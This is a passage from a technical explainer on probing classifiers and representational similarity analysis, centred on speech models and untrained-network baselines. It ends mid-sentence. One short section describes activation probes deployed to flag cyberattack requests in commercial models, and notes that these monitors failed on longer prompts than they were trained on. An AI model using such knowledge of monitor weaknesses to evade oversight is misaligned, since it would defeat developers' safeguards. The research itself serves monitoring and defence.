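# How to analyse neural network representations reliably

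## What representation analysis is

Representation analysis is the study of what information a neural network's internal activity carries about its input. Researchers run a text, sound or image through the network, record the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and test whether those numbers carry information about some property of the input, such as which speech sound a person is making or which word in a sentence is the verb. They do this because engineers specify how a network learns and have to find out afterwards what it has learned. Most of the work relies on two tools. A probe is a small model that predicts the property from the network's activity. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how similar the network's activity is for different inputs with how similar those inputs are by some outside standard.

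### From a sound clip to a representation

To prepare a recording of someone saying "cat" for a neural network, software cuts it into frames, short slices of about 25 milliseconds, and describes each frame by a list of numbers, such as the energy at different pitches. These numbers enter the network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer is a set of units. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero.

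Suppose a frame is the two numbers (2, 1), and the first layer has two units with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first unit computes 2 − 1 = 1. The second computes −2 + 1 = −1, which the rule turns into 0. The outputs 1 and 0 are the layer's activations, and they become the input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is useful, such as a correct transcript.

The representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations that the network produces there, in this case (1, 0). In wav2vec2, a much-studied speech model, each of the 12 main layers produces a vector of 768 numbers for every frame of audio. Text models produce a vector for each word or part of a word instead. Researchers can study these vectors separately (local scope) or pool them, often by averaging, into one vector for the whole clip or sentence (global scope). The network under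 study is called the target model.

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "representation" in a weak sense, in which every layer has a representation of every input and the open question is what can be read from it. Philosophers of cognitive science mean something stronger. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can be wrong about the property.

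### Training a probe

Suppose the property of interest is the phoneme, the unit of sound that distinguishes "cat" from "bat". The researcher collects recordings with a phoneme label for every frame, runs them through the target model and stores the representations from one layer. The target model's weights stay frozen, so training the probe can't change the model.

The simplest common probe is linear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write it as

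ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the representation, W is a table of weights, b is a set of offsets, and g turns the resulting scores into a prediction. With 768 activations and 40 phonemes, W has 30,720 entries. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the prediction error on labelled examples. A more flexible probe puts one or more nonlinear layers between h and the prediction, and can pick up patterns that no weighted sum would catch.

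A probe with 30,000 parameters can partly memorise its training examples, so it has to be scored on data it wasn't trained on. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) sampled about 230,000 frames for their speech models and kept a fifth of the data for testing. Training and testing a probe at every layer shows where in the network the property is easiest to predict.

### Comparing similarities

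RSA needs no such training in its basic form. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* because the units of a computer model do not match up one to one with the channels of a brain recording, so researchers cannot compare the two sets of activity directly. RSA instead compares the relations between stimuli in the model with those in the brain recording. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, a guide for brain researchers, likens this to comparing the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo. The cities differ enormously in area, but one can still check whether places that are close together in one have counterparts that are close together in the other.

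The spoken words "cat", "bat", "bad" and "moon", each with three phonemes, make an example small enough to work by hand. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) calculate the similarity of two phoneme strings by dividing the number of single-phoneme edits needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer string, then subtracting the result from 1. Turning "cat" into "bat" takes one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

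Suppose one layer of the network has two units, and its pooled representations are (5, 0) for "cat", (4, 3) for "bat", (3, 4) for "bad" and (0, 5) for "moon". Similarity between representations is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. All four vectors have length 5, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by 25. For "cat" and "bat", this gives (5 × 4 + 0 × 3) / 25 = 0.80.

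| Pair | Phoneme similarity | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| cat, bat | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat, bad | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| cat, moon | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| bat, bad | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| bat, moon | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| bad, moon | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns, normally Pearson's r. The phoneme column averages 0.28 and the activation column 0.63. Multiplying each pair's two deviations from those averages and adding up the six products gives 0.329. The squared deviations add up to 0.537 in the phoneme column and 0.565 in the activation column, so r is 0.329 / √(0.537 × 0.565), or about 0.60. The last row lowers r considerably because this layer places "bad" close to "moon", although the two words share no phoneme.

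With only four stimuli, the score of 0.60 is almost worthless as evidence. There are 24 ways to assign the four words to the four activation vectors, and 4 of them give a correlation of 0.60, the highest possible here. A random assignment would therefore do as well one time in six.

### Why a score needs a baseline

Probe scores have the same weakness. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), a critical review of the method, asks whether a hypothetical performance of 87.8 is high or low, which readers can't tell from the number alone.

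The most basic comparison is with chance, the score from random guessing, which is 50% for two equally likely labels and 2.5% for forty. Real labels are rarely equally common, so another comparison is the majority-class baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. If 30% of the frames in a dataset are silence, always answering "silence" is right 30% of the time. Chrupała and colleagues report the share of this baseline's errors that the probe removes. If Belinkov's 87.8 is a percentage of correct answers, the probe makes 12.2 errors per hundred. That is 39% fewer than the baseline if the most common label covers 80% of the data, and 86% fewer if it covers 10%. If it covers 90%, the probe does worse than the baseline.

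Such corrections do not make scores for two different properties comparable. Shen and colleagues identified the speaker from wav2vec2's best layer with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, weighting all labels equally in both cases. They conclude "nothing definitive" about which property matters more to the representation, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

Beating chance and the majority class is also weak evidence when simple features of the input predict the answer. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) computed what he calls a floor for four well-known probing results on language models. The floor is the score that a predictor reaches from simple surface features of the input, with no access to the network. One result concerned Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, whose activations are said to encode the state of the board. Chance for guessing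 whether a square is black, white or empty was 46%. A linear probe scored 74%, but a predictor that tracked who placed each disc, and ignored all the captures that flip discs, scored 80%. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, a linear probe reached 99% against a floor of 81%, so the representation does contain information that the list of placements lacks.

Garg's other results were also mixed. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 94% to 98%, but using only word patterns in the conversations gave 92% to 98%. Because the conversations were role-played to reveal those attributes, the result doesn't show whether the model represents them. Probes for the coordinates of places around the world, however, scored well above their baseline.

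A score also has an upper limit, which depends on how informative the input is. In a simulation where Garg could calculate that limit exactly, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data, while the limit fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The score fell because the new data was less informative, not because the representation had got worse.

### Four claims that one score cannot settle

Suppose a phoneme probe beats all of these baselines. Researchers have taken such a result to mean that phonemes are decodable from the layer, that they are easy to decode, that training put them there, and that the model uses them. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

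A property is decodable when a probe of a stated kind can predict it from a representation better than a stated baseline. A held-out score above that baseline establishes this only for the probe and dataset tested. This is a modest finding. In a speech model, for example, no layer can contain more information about the phonemes than the recording did, and a powerful enough probe could have decoded them from the recording directly. A probe's failure shows even less, because the property may still be represented. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, cite a study of face-sensitive areas in the macaque brain, where a classifier could not tell faces apart from brain scans, although recordings from single neurons showed that the areas represent identity strongly.

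A layer can put information into a more convenient form. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, the cells of the retina already carry all the information the visual system has to act on, but not in a form that a later neuron could easily read out to guide action. Researchers who claim that a property is easy to decode therefore have to report how simple the probe was and check how much of the accuracy came from the probe's own learning, for instance with a control task that uses random labels. A property can also be easy to decode without being prominent in the representation. In versions of wav2vec2 tuned to identify speakers, Shen and colleagues could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, even though phonetic features accounted for almost none of the variation in those layers' activations.

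Easy decoding also doesn't show that a network learned anything. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated data from two hidden quantities and passed it through networks with random weights. Once a network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly. Before attributing a probe's success to training, a researcher has to compare the trained model with untrained models that have the same architecture and random weights.

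The claim that the model uses the property is the strongest, and a probe score alone can't support it. In brain research, Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which a classifier read the direction of motion from the primary visual cortex with 86% accuracy and from area V5/MT+ with 65%, although V5/MT+ is the region specialised for motion. Ranking the regions by decodability would have picked the wrong one. Papers on language models, such as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), also distinguish between what can be decoded and what the model uses. Evidence of use has to come from an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and observes the effect on the output.

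### Where the methods came from

Language and speech research adopted both tools from neuroscience or at about the same time as neuroscience did. In 2001 Haxby and colleagues showed that patterns of activity in the visual cortex distinguished faces from other objects, even when the analysis left out the supposed face area. In 2005 Kamitani and Tong decoded the orientation of striped patterns from early visual cortex. Ritchie and colleagues trace to this period the "decoder's dictum", their name for the belief that if information can be decoded from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They argue that the dictum is false because a classifier will use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

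RSA followed in 2008, with roots in older psychological work on similarity. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an early application that compared the responses of humans and monkeys to the same pictures, even though the human data came from scans and the monkey data from single cells. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) released software for RSA in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*.

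People were looking inside artificial networks by 1991, when, as Barez and colleagues mention, Elman analysed the hidden states of a small language network. Belinkov dates the first studies that fit the probing framework to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors. In 2016 several groups extended the idea to translation systems, sentence vectors and image models. In 2017 Alishahi and colleagues, and Belinkov and Glass, predicted phonemes from the layers of speech networks and reported which layers encoded them best. Chrupała and colleagues observed in 2020 that none of these phoneme studies had run the same classifier on a network with random weights.

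### What probes are for now

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses the weights of its probes as well as their accuracy. It treats each probe's weight vector as a direction and compares the directions to see how moral concepts relate. Neuroscientists still use RSA. For example, *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* uses it to study mental imagery by combining two kinds of brain recording.

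The larger change is that probes now run in commercial systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now runs in the public versions of its Gemini models. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. In one arrangement, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a second language model. This made fewer errors than the second model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model generates it, so that a system can step in partway through a harmful answer.

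A monitor of this kind needs only the first of the four claims, decodability, to be true. Barez and colleagues accordingly count detection and early triage among the proper uses of probes, but not judging whether a model is safe or aligned. Decodability must still hold on the inputs the monitor will receive. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and they had to redesign the probes to fix this.

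## The speech study that showed the risk of a single probe

A monitor works equally well whether training created the information it reads or random weights would have supplied it too, but a claim about what a network has learned depends on that difference. In a 2020 study of speech networks, Chrupała and colleagues measured the encoding of phonemes in trained networks and in copies with random weights, using two tools at two timescales. The most common method is a probe on single time steps. In the recurrent networks, it gave nearly the same score with and without training, while measurements on whole utterances showed a clear difference.

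They had reason to check, because Zhang and Bowman had found in 2018 that untrained recurrent networks can carry substantial linguistic information. The existing phoneme studies had no untrained baselines and had probed only one frame at a time.

### Three speech networks

The transformer recogniser is a ready-made speech-to-text system from the ESPnet toolkit. In a transformer layer, the new vector for each time step is a weighted mix of the vectors for all time steps. The system's encoder, the part that turns audio into representations, has 12 such layers, each producing 512 activations per time step. It was trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and its word error rate is 2.6% on the clean test recordings and 5.7% on the harder ones.

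The speech–image network learned to match photographs with spoken captions from the Flickr8K dataset, and never received a transcript. Its speech encoder has a convolutional layer, which scans the input with small filters, followed by four recurrent layers. A recurrent layer processes the recording one time step at a time, combining each step's input with its own activations from the previous step. This network's recurrent layers run both forwards and backwards. A final layer pools all time steps into one vector for the caption. Training makes that vector more similar to the vector of the matching photograph than to those of other photographs.

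The recurrent recogniser is a compromise between these two. It has almost the same encoder as the speech–image network and learned from the same spoken captions, but it was trained to transcribe them. Its layers process the speech in one direction only, because the two-way version did not fit in memory. It is a poor recogniser, with a word error rate of 24.4%. Chrupała and colleagues built it to resemble the speech–image network as closely as possible, so that the two would differ mainly in what they were trained to do.

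### Six measurements on every layer

Each tool has a local version, for one time step, and a global version, for the whole utterance:

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | predicts the phoneme at one time step | predicts which phonemes occur anywhere in the utterance |
| RSA | tests whether time steps with the same phoneme have similar activations | tests whether utterances with similar phoneme strings have similar pooled activations |

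The global versions use two kinds of pooling, so there are six measurements per layer, each made on both a trained and an untrained network. For methods with parameters of their own, the plots show three runs of the analysis with different seeds. The speech network is not retrained for these runs.

For the probes, the score is the reduction in the majority-class baseline's errors, called relative error reduction (RER):

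RER = (E_majority − E_probe) / E_majority

Suppose the most common phoneme covers 10% of the frames. Always guessing it gives an error rate of 90%. If a probe on the untrained network is wrong 54% of the time, its RER is (90 − 54) / 90 = 0.40. If a probe on the trained network is wrong 45% of the time, its RER is 0.50, and the learning effect is 0.10.

The global probe estimates, for each phoneme j, the probability that it occurs in the utterance:

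P(j | h) = sigmoid(W · Pool(h) + a)_j

Here h is the sequence of activation vectors, Pool turns it into one vector, W and a are the probe's weights and offsets, and the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The majority baseline is much stronger in this task. For a phoneme that occurs in 80% of utterances, the baseline's error rate is only 20%, so a global probe needs 90% accuracy to reach the RER of 0.50 that the local probe reached with 55%.

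Global RSA uses the string similarity from the "cat" and "bat" example. For two phoneme strings a and b,

sim(a, b) = 1 − Levenshtein(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

where Levenshtein(a, b) is the number of edits and |a| is the length of a. Local RSA has a cruder standard of comparison: two frames have similarity 1 if they carry the same phoneme label and 0 if they don't.

Mean pooling averages the activation vectors over time. Attention pooling takes a weighted average instead, and learns which time steps deserve more weight:

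Pool(h) = Σ_t α_t h_t, with α_t = exp(w · h_t) / Σ_j exp(w · h_j)

The vector w assigns each time step a score, w · h_t, and the exponentials turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Three time steps with scores 2, 0 and 0 get the weights 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If w is zero, all weights are equal and the result is the plain mean. Training adjusts w to give the best probe or RSA score, so attention pooling adds trainable parameters to RSA, which otherwise has none.

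RSA normally uses every pair of stimuli, as in the four-word example, but pairs that share a stimulus are not independent, so Chrupała and colleagues used each stimulus in only one pair. For the methods that need training, they trained on half of the data, tested on the other half after each pass through the training data, and reported the best score. Choosing the best score this way biases it slightly upward, for both trained and untrained networks.

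### Results for each network

The paper plots its scores across the layers. For the transformer recogniser, the local probe and all the global methods gave phoneme scores that peaked in the layers just before the last and were far higher for the trained network than for the untrained one. Only local RSA gave a different result, with low correlations in every layer and little difference between the trained and untrained networks.

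Most measurements showed that the speech–image network encoded phonemes best in its third and fourth recurrent layers. The choice of scope changed how the trained and untrained networks compared. Both local methods gave the two networks similar scores at every layer, but with global methods the scores diverged from the first recurrent layer onwards.

The recurrent recogniser showed the same pattern, with higher global probe scores and steeper curves. Chrupała and colleagues suggest that transcription may depend on phonemes more directly than matching captions to images does.

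The similar local scores come partly from how well the untrained recurrent networks did. Their scores rose in the higher layers, probably because each recurrent layer mixes in context from neighbouring time steps, while the curve for the untrained transformer stayed flat. Had they used only the local probe, the researchers write, they would have concluded that learning has "only a weak effect" on the encoding of phonology in recurrent networks. (Their introduction is more cautious and describes the small difference for one network only.)

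Attention pooling gave more erratic results than mean pooling. The researchers thought this was because the pooling weights are difficult to train and need more careful tuning than a plain average.

### Why local RSA was weak

Chrupała and colleagues suggest that local RSA suffered from range restriction. They compared a continuous quantity, the similarity of two activation vectors, with a binary one, whether the phonemes match, and most randomly chosen pairs don't match. The correlation for such data is

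r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

where M₁ is the average similarity of matching pairs, M₀ that of non-matching pairs, s the standard deviation over all pairs, and p the share of pairs that match. With 40 equally common phonemes, p is 1/40 and the square root is 0.16. With equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs it would be 0.50. Matching pairs could be a full standard deviation more similar than the others, and r would still be only 0.16. If the similarities follow a bell curve, r can't exceed about 0.37 even when every matching pair is more similar than every non-matching one.

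Range restriction explains the low scores better than it explains the missing gap. The same factor applies to the trained and the untrained network, so if training had doubled the difference between M₁ and M₀ relative to s, it would have doubled r too. The researchers say only that range restriction is "possibly" involved, and they report no test with a balanced sample of pairs.

Cosine similarity may also be part of the problem. It combines all activations, whether or not they carry phoneme information, whereas a probe can learn to ignore the irrelevant ones. Huo and Dunbar (2026) point out in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* that irrelevant dimensions can mask information that a network represents accurately in a few directions.

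### Ruling out the pictures

In the speech–image network, a layer could also get a positive RSA score without encoding phonemes. Captions of two photographs of dogs running on grass share many words, and therefore many phonemes. A layer that encoded only what the photographs show would give these captions similar activations, which would produce a positive score.

To control for this, the researchers calculated how much the activations add to a prediction that already uses the images. Let Y be the phoneme-string similarity of each pair of captions, X the similarity of their activations, and Z the similarity of their images. The coefficient of partial determination is

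R²partial(Y, X | Z) = (e(Z) − e(X, Z)) / e(Z)

where e(Z) is the squared error when a linear regression predicts Y from the images alone, and e(X, Z) is the error when it also has the activations. If the error falls from 50 to 42, the coefficient is 8/50 = 0.16. The plots show its square root, 0.40 in this example, which is on the same scale as a correlation. In the top recurrent layers, activation similarity still contributed substantially to predicting phoneme similarity, so the images don't explain the result away.

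### Recommendations and caveats

Chrupała and colleagues make three tentative recommendations. The first is to run every analysis on randomly initialised networks as a baseline, because most scores on such networks were well above zero and some came close to the scores on trained networks. The second is not to rely on a single method, even a widely used one such as the local probe. The third is to consider global methods as a complement to local ones, since the global methods gave more consistent results. Members of the team later compared methods in a 2021 study of discrete speech codes.

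The researchers also describe their study as a first step. They could not easily vary one thing at a time, because a new training task or dataset can force changes to the architecture. The transformer and recurrent recognisers differ in their training data and input features as well as their layers, so the contrast between them can't be attributed to architecture alone.

Changing the method also changes what is measured. The global probe ignores phoneme order, which global RSA takes into account. "Cat" and "tack" contain the same three phonemes, so the global probe has the same targets for both, but the string similarity that global RSA uses is 0.33 for the pair. Switching from local to global scope changes the task from identifying one phoneme to detecting many.

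Global scores can also reflect the length of the utterance. Turning a string of 10 phonemes into one of 30 takes at least 20 insertions, so their similarity is at most 1/3, whatever the phonemes are. A layer that encoded only length could therefore get a positive global RSA score. Two of the 2020 researchers later helped address a related problem. In *Wave to Syntax*, Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) predicted the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree from pooled speech representations and compared the results with predictions from the number of words alone.

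### The risk of circularity

The 2020 paper includes the standard that a good method is sensitive to learning and clearly separates trained from untrained networks. Choosing methods by this standard is risky. If a researcher tries six methods, keeps the four with the largest gap between trained and untrained networks, and reports that all four show an effect of learning, the selection has guaranteed that result.

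Chrupała and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by publishing all six measurements for all three networks, including those that show little. The risk is greater for anyone who chooses global methods for their sensitivity to learning and then presents the gap as a discovery.

The local probe may also not have been wrong. It measured how well a linear classifier can identify the phoneme at a single time step, and training may have changed that very little in the recurrent networks. Training must have changed something, since a network with random weights can't transcribe speech, but that change need not make phonemes easier to decode from single time steps. It would have been a mistake to draw a general conclusion about phonology from this narrow result.

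One way to avoid this circularity is to choose methods by a criterion that doesn't involve the learning effect. Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, did this for HuBERT, a speech transformer trained without transcripts. Their probes scored close to the maximum on the trained network, which could have hidden real differences, so they reduced each representation to its main directions of variation. They used control tests to decide how many directions to keep. The representation should distinguish consonants from vowels and stressed from unstressed vowels, but it should not reveal whether the sound four positions away is a consonant or a vowel. They kept the number of directions that gave the largest difference between the two kinds of test, which was 16 for both the speech-trained and the random network. The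 speech-trained network still did better than the random one at distinguishing sounds such as "p" and "b".

A layer's usefulness for practical tasks is another independent criterion. In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) scored each layer by how strongly its activations correlate with word labels. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most. They then tested how well each layer worked as input for tasks such as speech recognition. The two rankings of layers agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.90.

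Sensitivity is still a common argument for choosing a measure. de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) avoid classification accuracy in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, partly because earlier work found other measures more sensitive to small differences between stages of training. That argument alone has the same weakness as the 2020 standard. A stronger reason they give is that the other measures also followed changes in the networks' behaviour more closely.

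### How much of the gap comes from pooling

The 2020 paper gives evidence that pooling puts untrained recurrent networks at a disadvantage. When Chrupała and colleagues averaged the random speech–image network's activations over an utterance, the positive and negative values mostly cancelled out, leaving vectors close to zero. This did not happen with the trained network. The researchers conclude that the pooled random vectors were uninformative for the global probe.

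Averaging should cause some cancellation. The average of N unrelated values that vary around zero has a standard deviation 1/√N times that of a single value, so averaging over 400 time steps would shrink it to a twentieth. Neighbouring time steps in speech are related, so the shrinkage is smaller. A global score therefore depends both on how much phoneme information single time steps carry and on how much of it remains after averaging. In the recurrent networks, the local probe showed little difference in the information at single time steps, so much of the global gap may come from differences in how much remains after averaging.

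Small values alone don't remove information. A linear probe can compensate with larger weights, although its training may be slow to find them, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length. Global RSA with mean pooling involves no training and still showed the gap, so a badly trained probe can't be the whole explanation. Averaging loses more information when it cancels the pattern that distinguishes one utterance from another. Rescaling all pooled activations to the same spread before probing would help separate the two effects. Huo and Dunbar rescale single frames this way, but the 2020 paper mentions no such step.

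The trained speech–image network also had an advantage in the global tests. It pools its own top layer to produce the vector it compares with a photograph, so its training favoured activations that remain informative after pooling. That is an effect of learning, but a narrower one than learning to encode phonemes. It can't fully explain the global results, because the recurrent recogniser had even higher global probe scores and doesn't compress the utterance into a single vector.

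None of this affects the transformer recogniser, where the local probe showed a large gap without pooling. For the recurrent networks, the safest conclusion is that training greatly increased the phoneme information in utterance averages but only slightly increased what a linear probe could decode from single time steps.

Later researchers have often chosen a scope between these two. Martin and colleagues average the frames within one speech sound, and others average within a word. By Huo and Dunbar's figures, a phoneme lasts about 65 milliseconds, or roughly three frames, so there are few frames to cancel each other out. Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid pooling so as not to impose units from text on speech, and instead give each frame the labels of the word it belongs to. They accept that single frames may under-represent structure that spans a longer stretch.

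### Untrained baselines in later speech research

After 2020, speech research turned to self-supervised transformers such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which learn without transcripts by predicting hidden stretches of audio. Untrained baselines are common but not standard in studies of these networks. In a sample of nine such studies from 2022 to 2026, four include a network with random weights, one starts its measurements after 100 training steps, one uses a network trained on other sounds, and three use other baselines.

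Pasad and colleagues compared eleven trained networks with a randomly initialised one, whose representations changed little from layer to layer. They conclude that the rises and falls across trained networks' layers come from training, not the architecture. Martin and colleagues found that speech sounds could be told apart using the activations of a randomly initialised HuBERT, with accuracy above chance but below that of the trained versions. They attribute part of the success of such tests to the large number of activations, because even a random projection into that many dimensions makes classes easier to separate.

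De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, trained probes to tell "l" from "r" and then played the networks sounds halfway between the two. English words can begin with "tr" and "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr", and people hear an ambiguous sound as whichever one is allowed. Networks trained on speech showed the same bias, but a random network and one trained on non-speech sounds did not. The random network still produced high values when the researchers summarised each layer by its largest difference, because the maximum of several noisy measurements is often large.

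*What has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?* (Dugonjić, Pupier and colleagues, 2024) probed a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 network for each French word's part of speech and for the relative position of its head, the word it depends on grammatically. The random network's part-of-speech score was about the same at every layer, like the untrained transformer's flat curve in 2020. In the trained network's final layers, accuracy for head position fell back to the random network's level, so probing only those layers for head position would have shown no effect of training.

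In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) followed wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT through training, starting at step 100. The study's scores in the table are F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.

| Study | Property | Random weights, or 100 steps | Trained |
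|---|---|---|---|
| de Heer Kloots and Zuidema | "l" or "r" | 62–71% | 90–99% |
| Dugonjić and colleagues | part of speech | 24% | up to 65.5% |
| Dugonjić and colleagues | position of the head | 35% | up to 52% |
| Tanibata and colleagues | high or low pitch for the speaker | 0.74 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Tanibata and colleagues | boundary between speech sounds | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76–0.79 |
| Tanibata and colleagues | position of word stress | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87–0.88 |
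| Tanibata and colleagues | phoneme, 38 classes | 0.18 | 0.76–0.83 |

The learning effect depends heavily on the property. Phoneme identity, where the recurrent networks of 2020 showed so little local difference, is the clearest case of learning in these transformers. For pitch and sound boundaries, the network is most of the way to its final score after 100 steps. A researcher who probed only the finished network could easily attribute both scores to training. Tanibata and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the early score comes from the architecture rather than the statistics of the audio. A network has also had a little training after 100 steps, and they trained each network only once.

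De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained six networks on Dutch speech and compared them with a wav2vec 2.0 network trained on 900 hours of non-speech sound. This baseline tests whether training on speech matters, whereas a baseline with random weights tests only whether training matters at all. Most of the speech-trained wav2vec 2.0 network's linguistic scores exceeded the non-speech baseline's after about 10,000 training steps, but the scores for parts of speech took about 25,000 steps and those for grammatical dependencies about 50,000. In the sixth layer of an early-stage HuBERT, the scores for these two properties were no better than the baseline's even after 100,000 steps.

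The three remaining studies chose baselines to rule out other explanations. *Wave to Syntax*, by Shen and colleagues, followed two of the 2020 recommendations by using two methods and pooled representations, but its baselines were word counts and lists of the words in each utterance. Comparisons with these baselines led Shen and colleagues to conclude that most of the grammatical information was tied to the words themselves. In its main experiments, the 2026 study by Shen and colleagues uses the majority class as the baseline for its decoding probes. Huo and Dunbar use label frequencies, and their word probes reach just over 90% accuracy in the best layers. Judging by the results for random networks, an untrained transformer would probably score far lower, but a label-frequency baseline can't measure the difference.

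## Why untrained networks score well

A probe can score well on a network with random weights even though the network has learned nothing. The score can come from the input, from the way the architecture combines inputs, from the probe's own training, or from a test set that repeats examples from the training set. Most high scores on untrained networks involve more than one of these.

### Random layers keep the input

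Take the simplest possible layer, h = Wx, which turns n input numbers into m activations with no further rule. Suppose a weighted sum of the inputs, v · x, reveals the property of interest. If m is at least n and the weights are independent draws from a bell curve, W has full column rank with probability 1, which means that different inputs always give different activations. The matrix WᵀW then has an inverse, and a probe on h can use the weights u = W(WᵀW)⁻¹v:

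u · h = vᵀ(WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀWx = v · x

For example, let h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and h₂ = 3x₁ − x₂. A linear probe on h can recover x₁ as (h₁ + 2h₂)/7, and any weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ is also a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. A linear probe can therefore compute the same functions before and after the layer, and any difference in score comes from how easily the probe trains.

Untrained networks score well on RSA for a similar reason. If a layer has m units and its weights have mean zero and variance σ², the expected dot product of two activation vectors is mσ² times the dot product of the two inputs. In a wide layer the actual value is close to this, so similar inputs produce similar activations.

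Real layers are not linear, but they still rarely destroy information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer language model with random weights gives different final states to different prompts with probability 1, and that ordinary training preserves this. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and unrounded numbers. In billions of comparisons on six trained models, they also found no two prompts that shared a state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a similar result for each layer of a transformer at initialisation. Neither proof implies that a simple probe can read the information, because two states may differ only slightly, in a direction the probe can't easily use.

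The first layer of a text model takes token embeddings as input, one stored vector per token. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) found that much of the part-of-speech information in BERT, a text transformer, is linearly available in these embeddings and remains so after they pass through random layers. In another experiment, the researchers probed the language model Pythia-160m for the coordinates of places. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and about 38% remained after a pass through randomised layers. Those embeddings came from the trained model, so the "untrained" score here partly reflects training.

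Methods that look for readable features instead of training a probe have the same problem. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies one such method to three language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 after training. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between embeddings that pass through the random layers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a related problem for sparse autoencoders.

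### Random nonlinear layers can make a property easier to read

A linear probe can also read some things from a random layer's output that it can't read from the layer's input. The standard example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. No linear probe can read XOR from the two bits, because it would need a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b that is positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the two positive scores gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and adding the two negative ones gives the same sum, which can't be both positive and negative.

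One extra unit, h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), solves the problem. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | h | x₁ + x₂ − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This unit's weights are hand-picked, but random weights also work. Some units must respond to (1, 1) differently from the sum of their responses to (1, 0) and (0, 1). A ReLU unit without an offset does this whenever its two weights have opposite signs, which happens half the time. The units with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) that processed the frame (2, 1) in the earlier example do this, and their outputs sum to XOR. A layer with a few dozen random units almost always contains a combination that computes XOR.

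Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022) proved a general version in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*. If a single random ReLU layer is wide enough, then with high probability it makes any two classes of points separated by a gap of at least δ linearly separable. Each unit has a flat boundary in the input space and outputs the distance to that boundary on one side and zero on the other. The proof goes through the points from the outermost inwards. For each point, it needs one unit that is active there and outputs zero for every point of the other class that is no further out. A wide random layer contains all these units by chance, and the probe can give the rest a weight of zero.

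The guarantee is much weaker at realistic sizes. For points within a distance R of the origin in d dimensions, one of their bounds puts the sufficient width at

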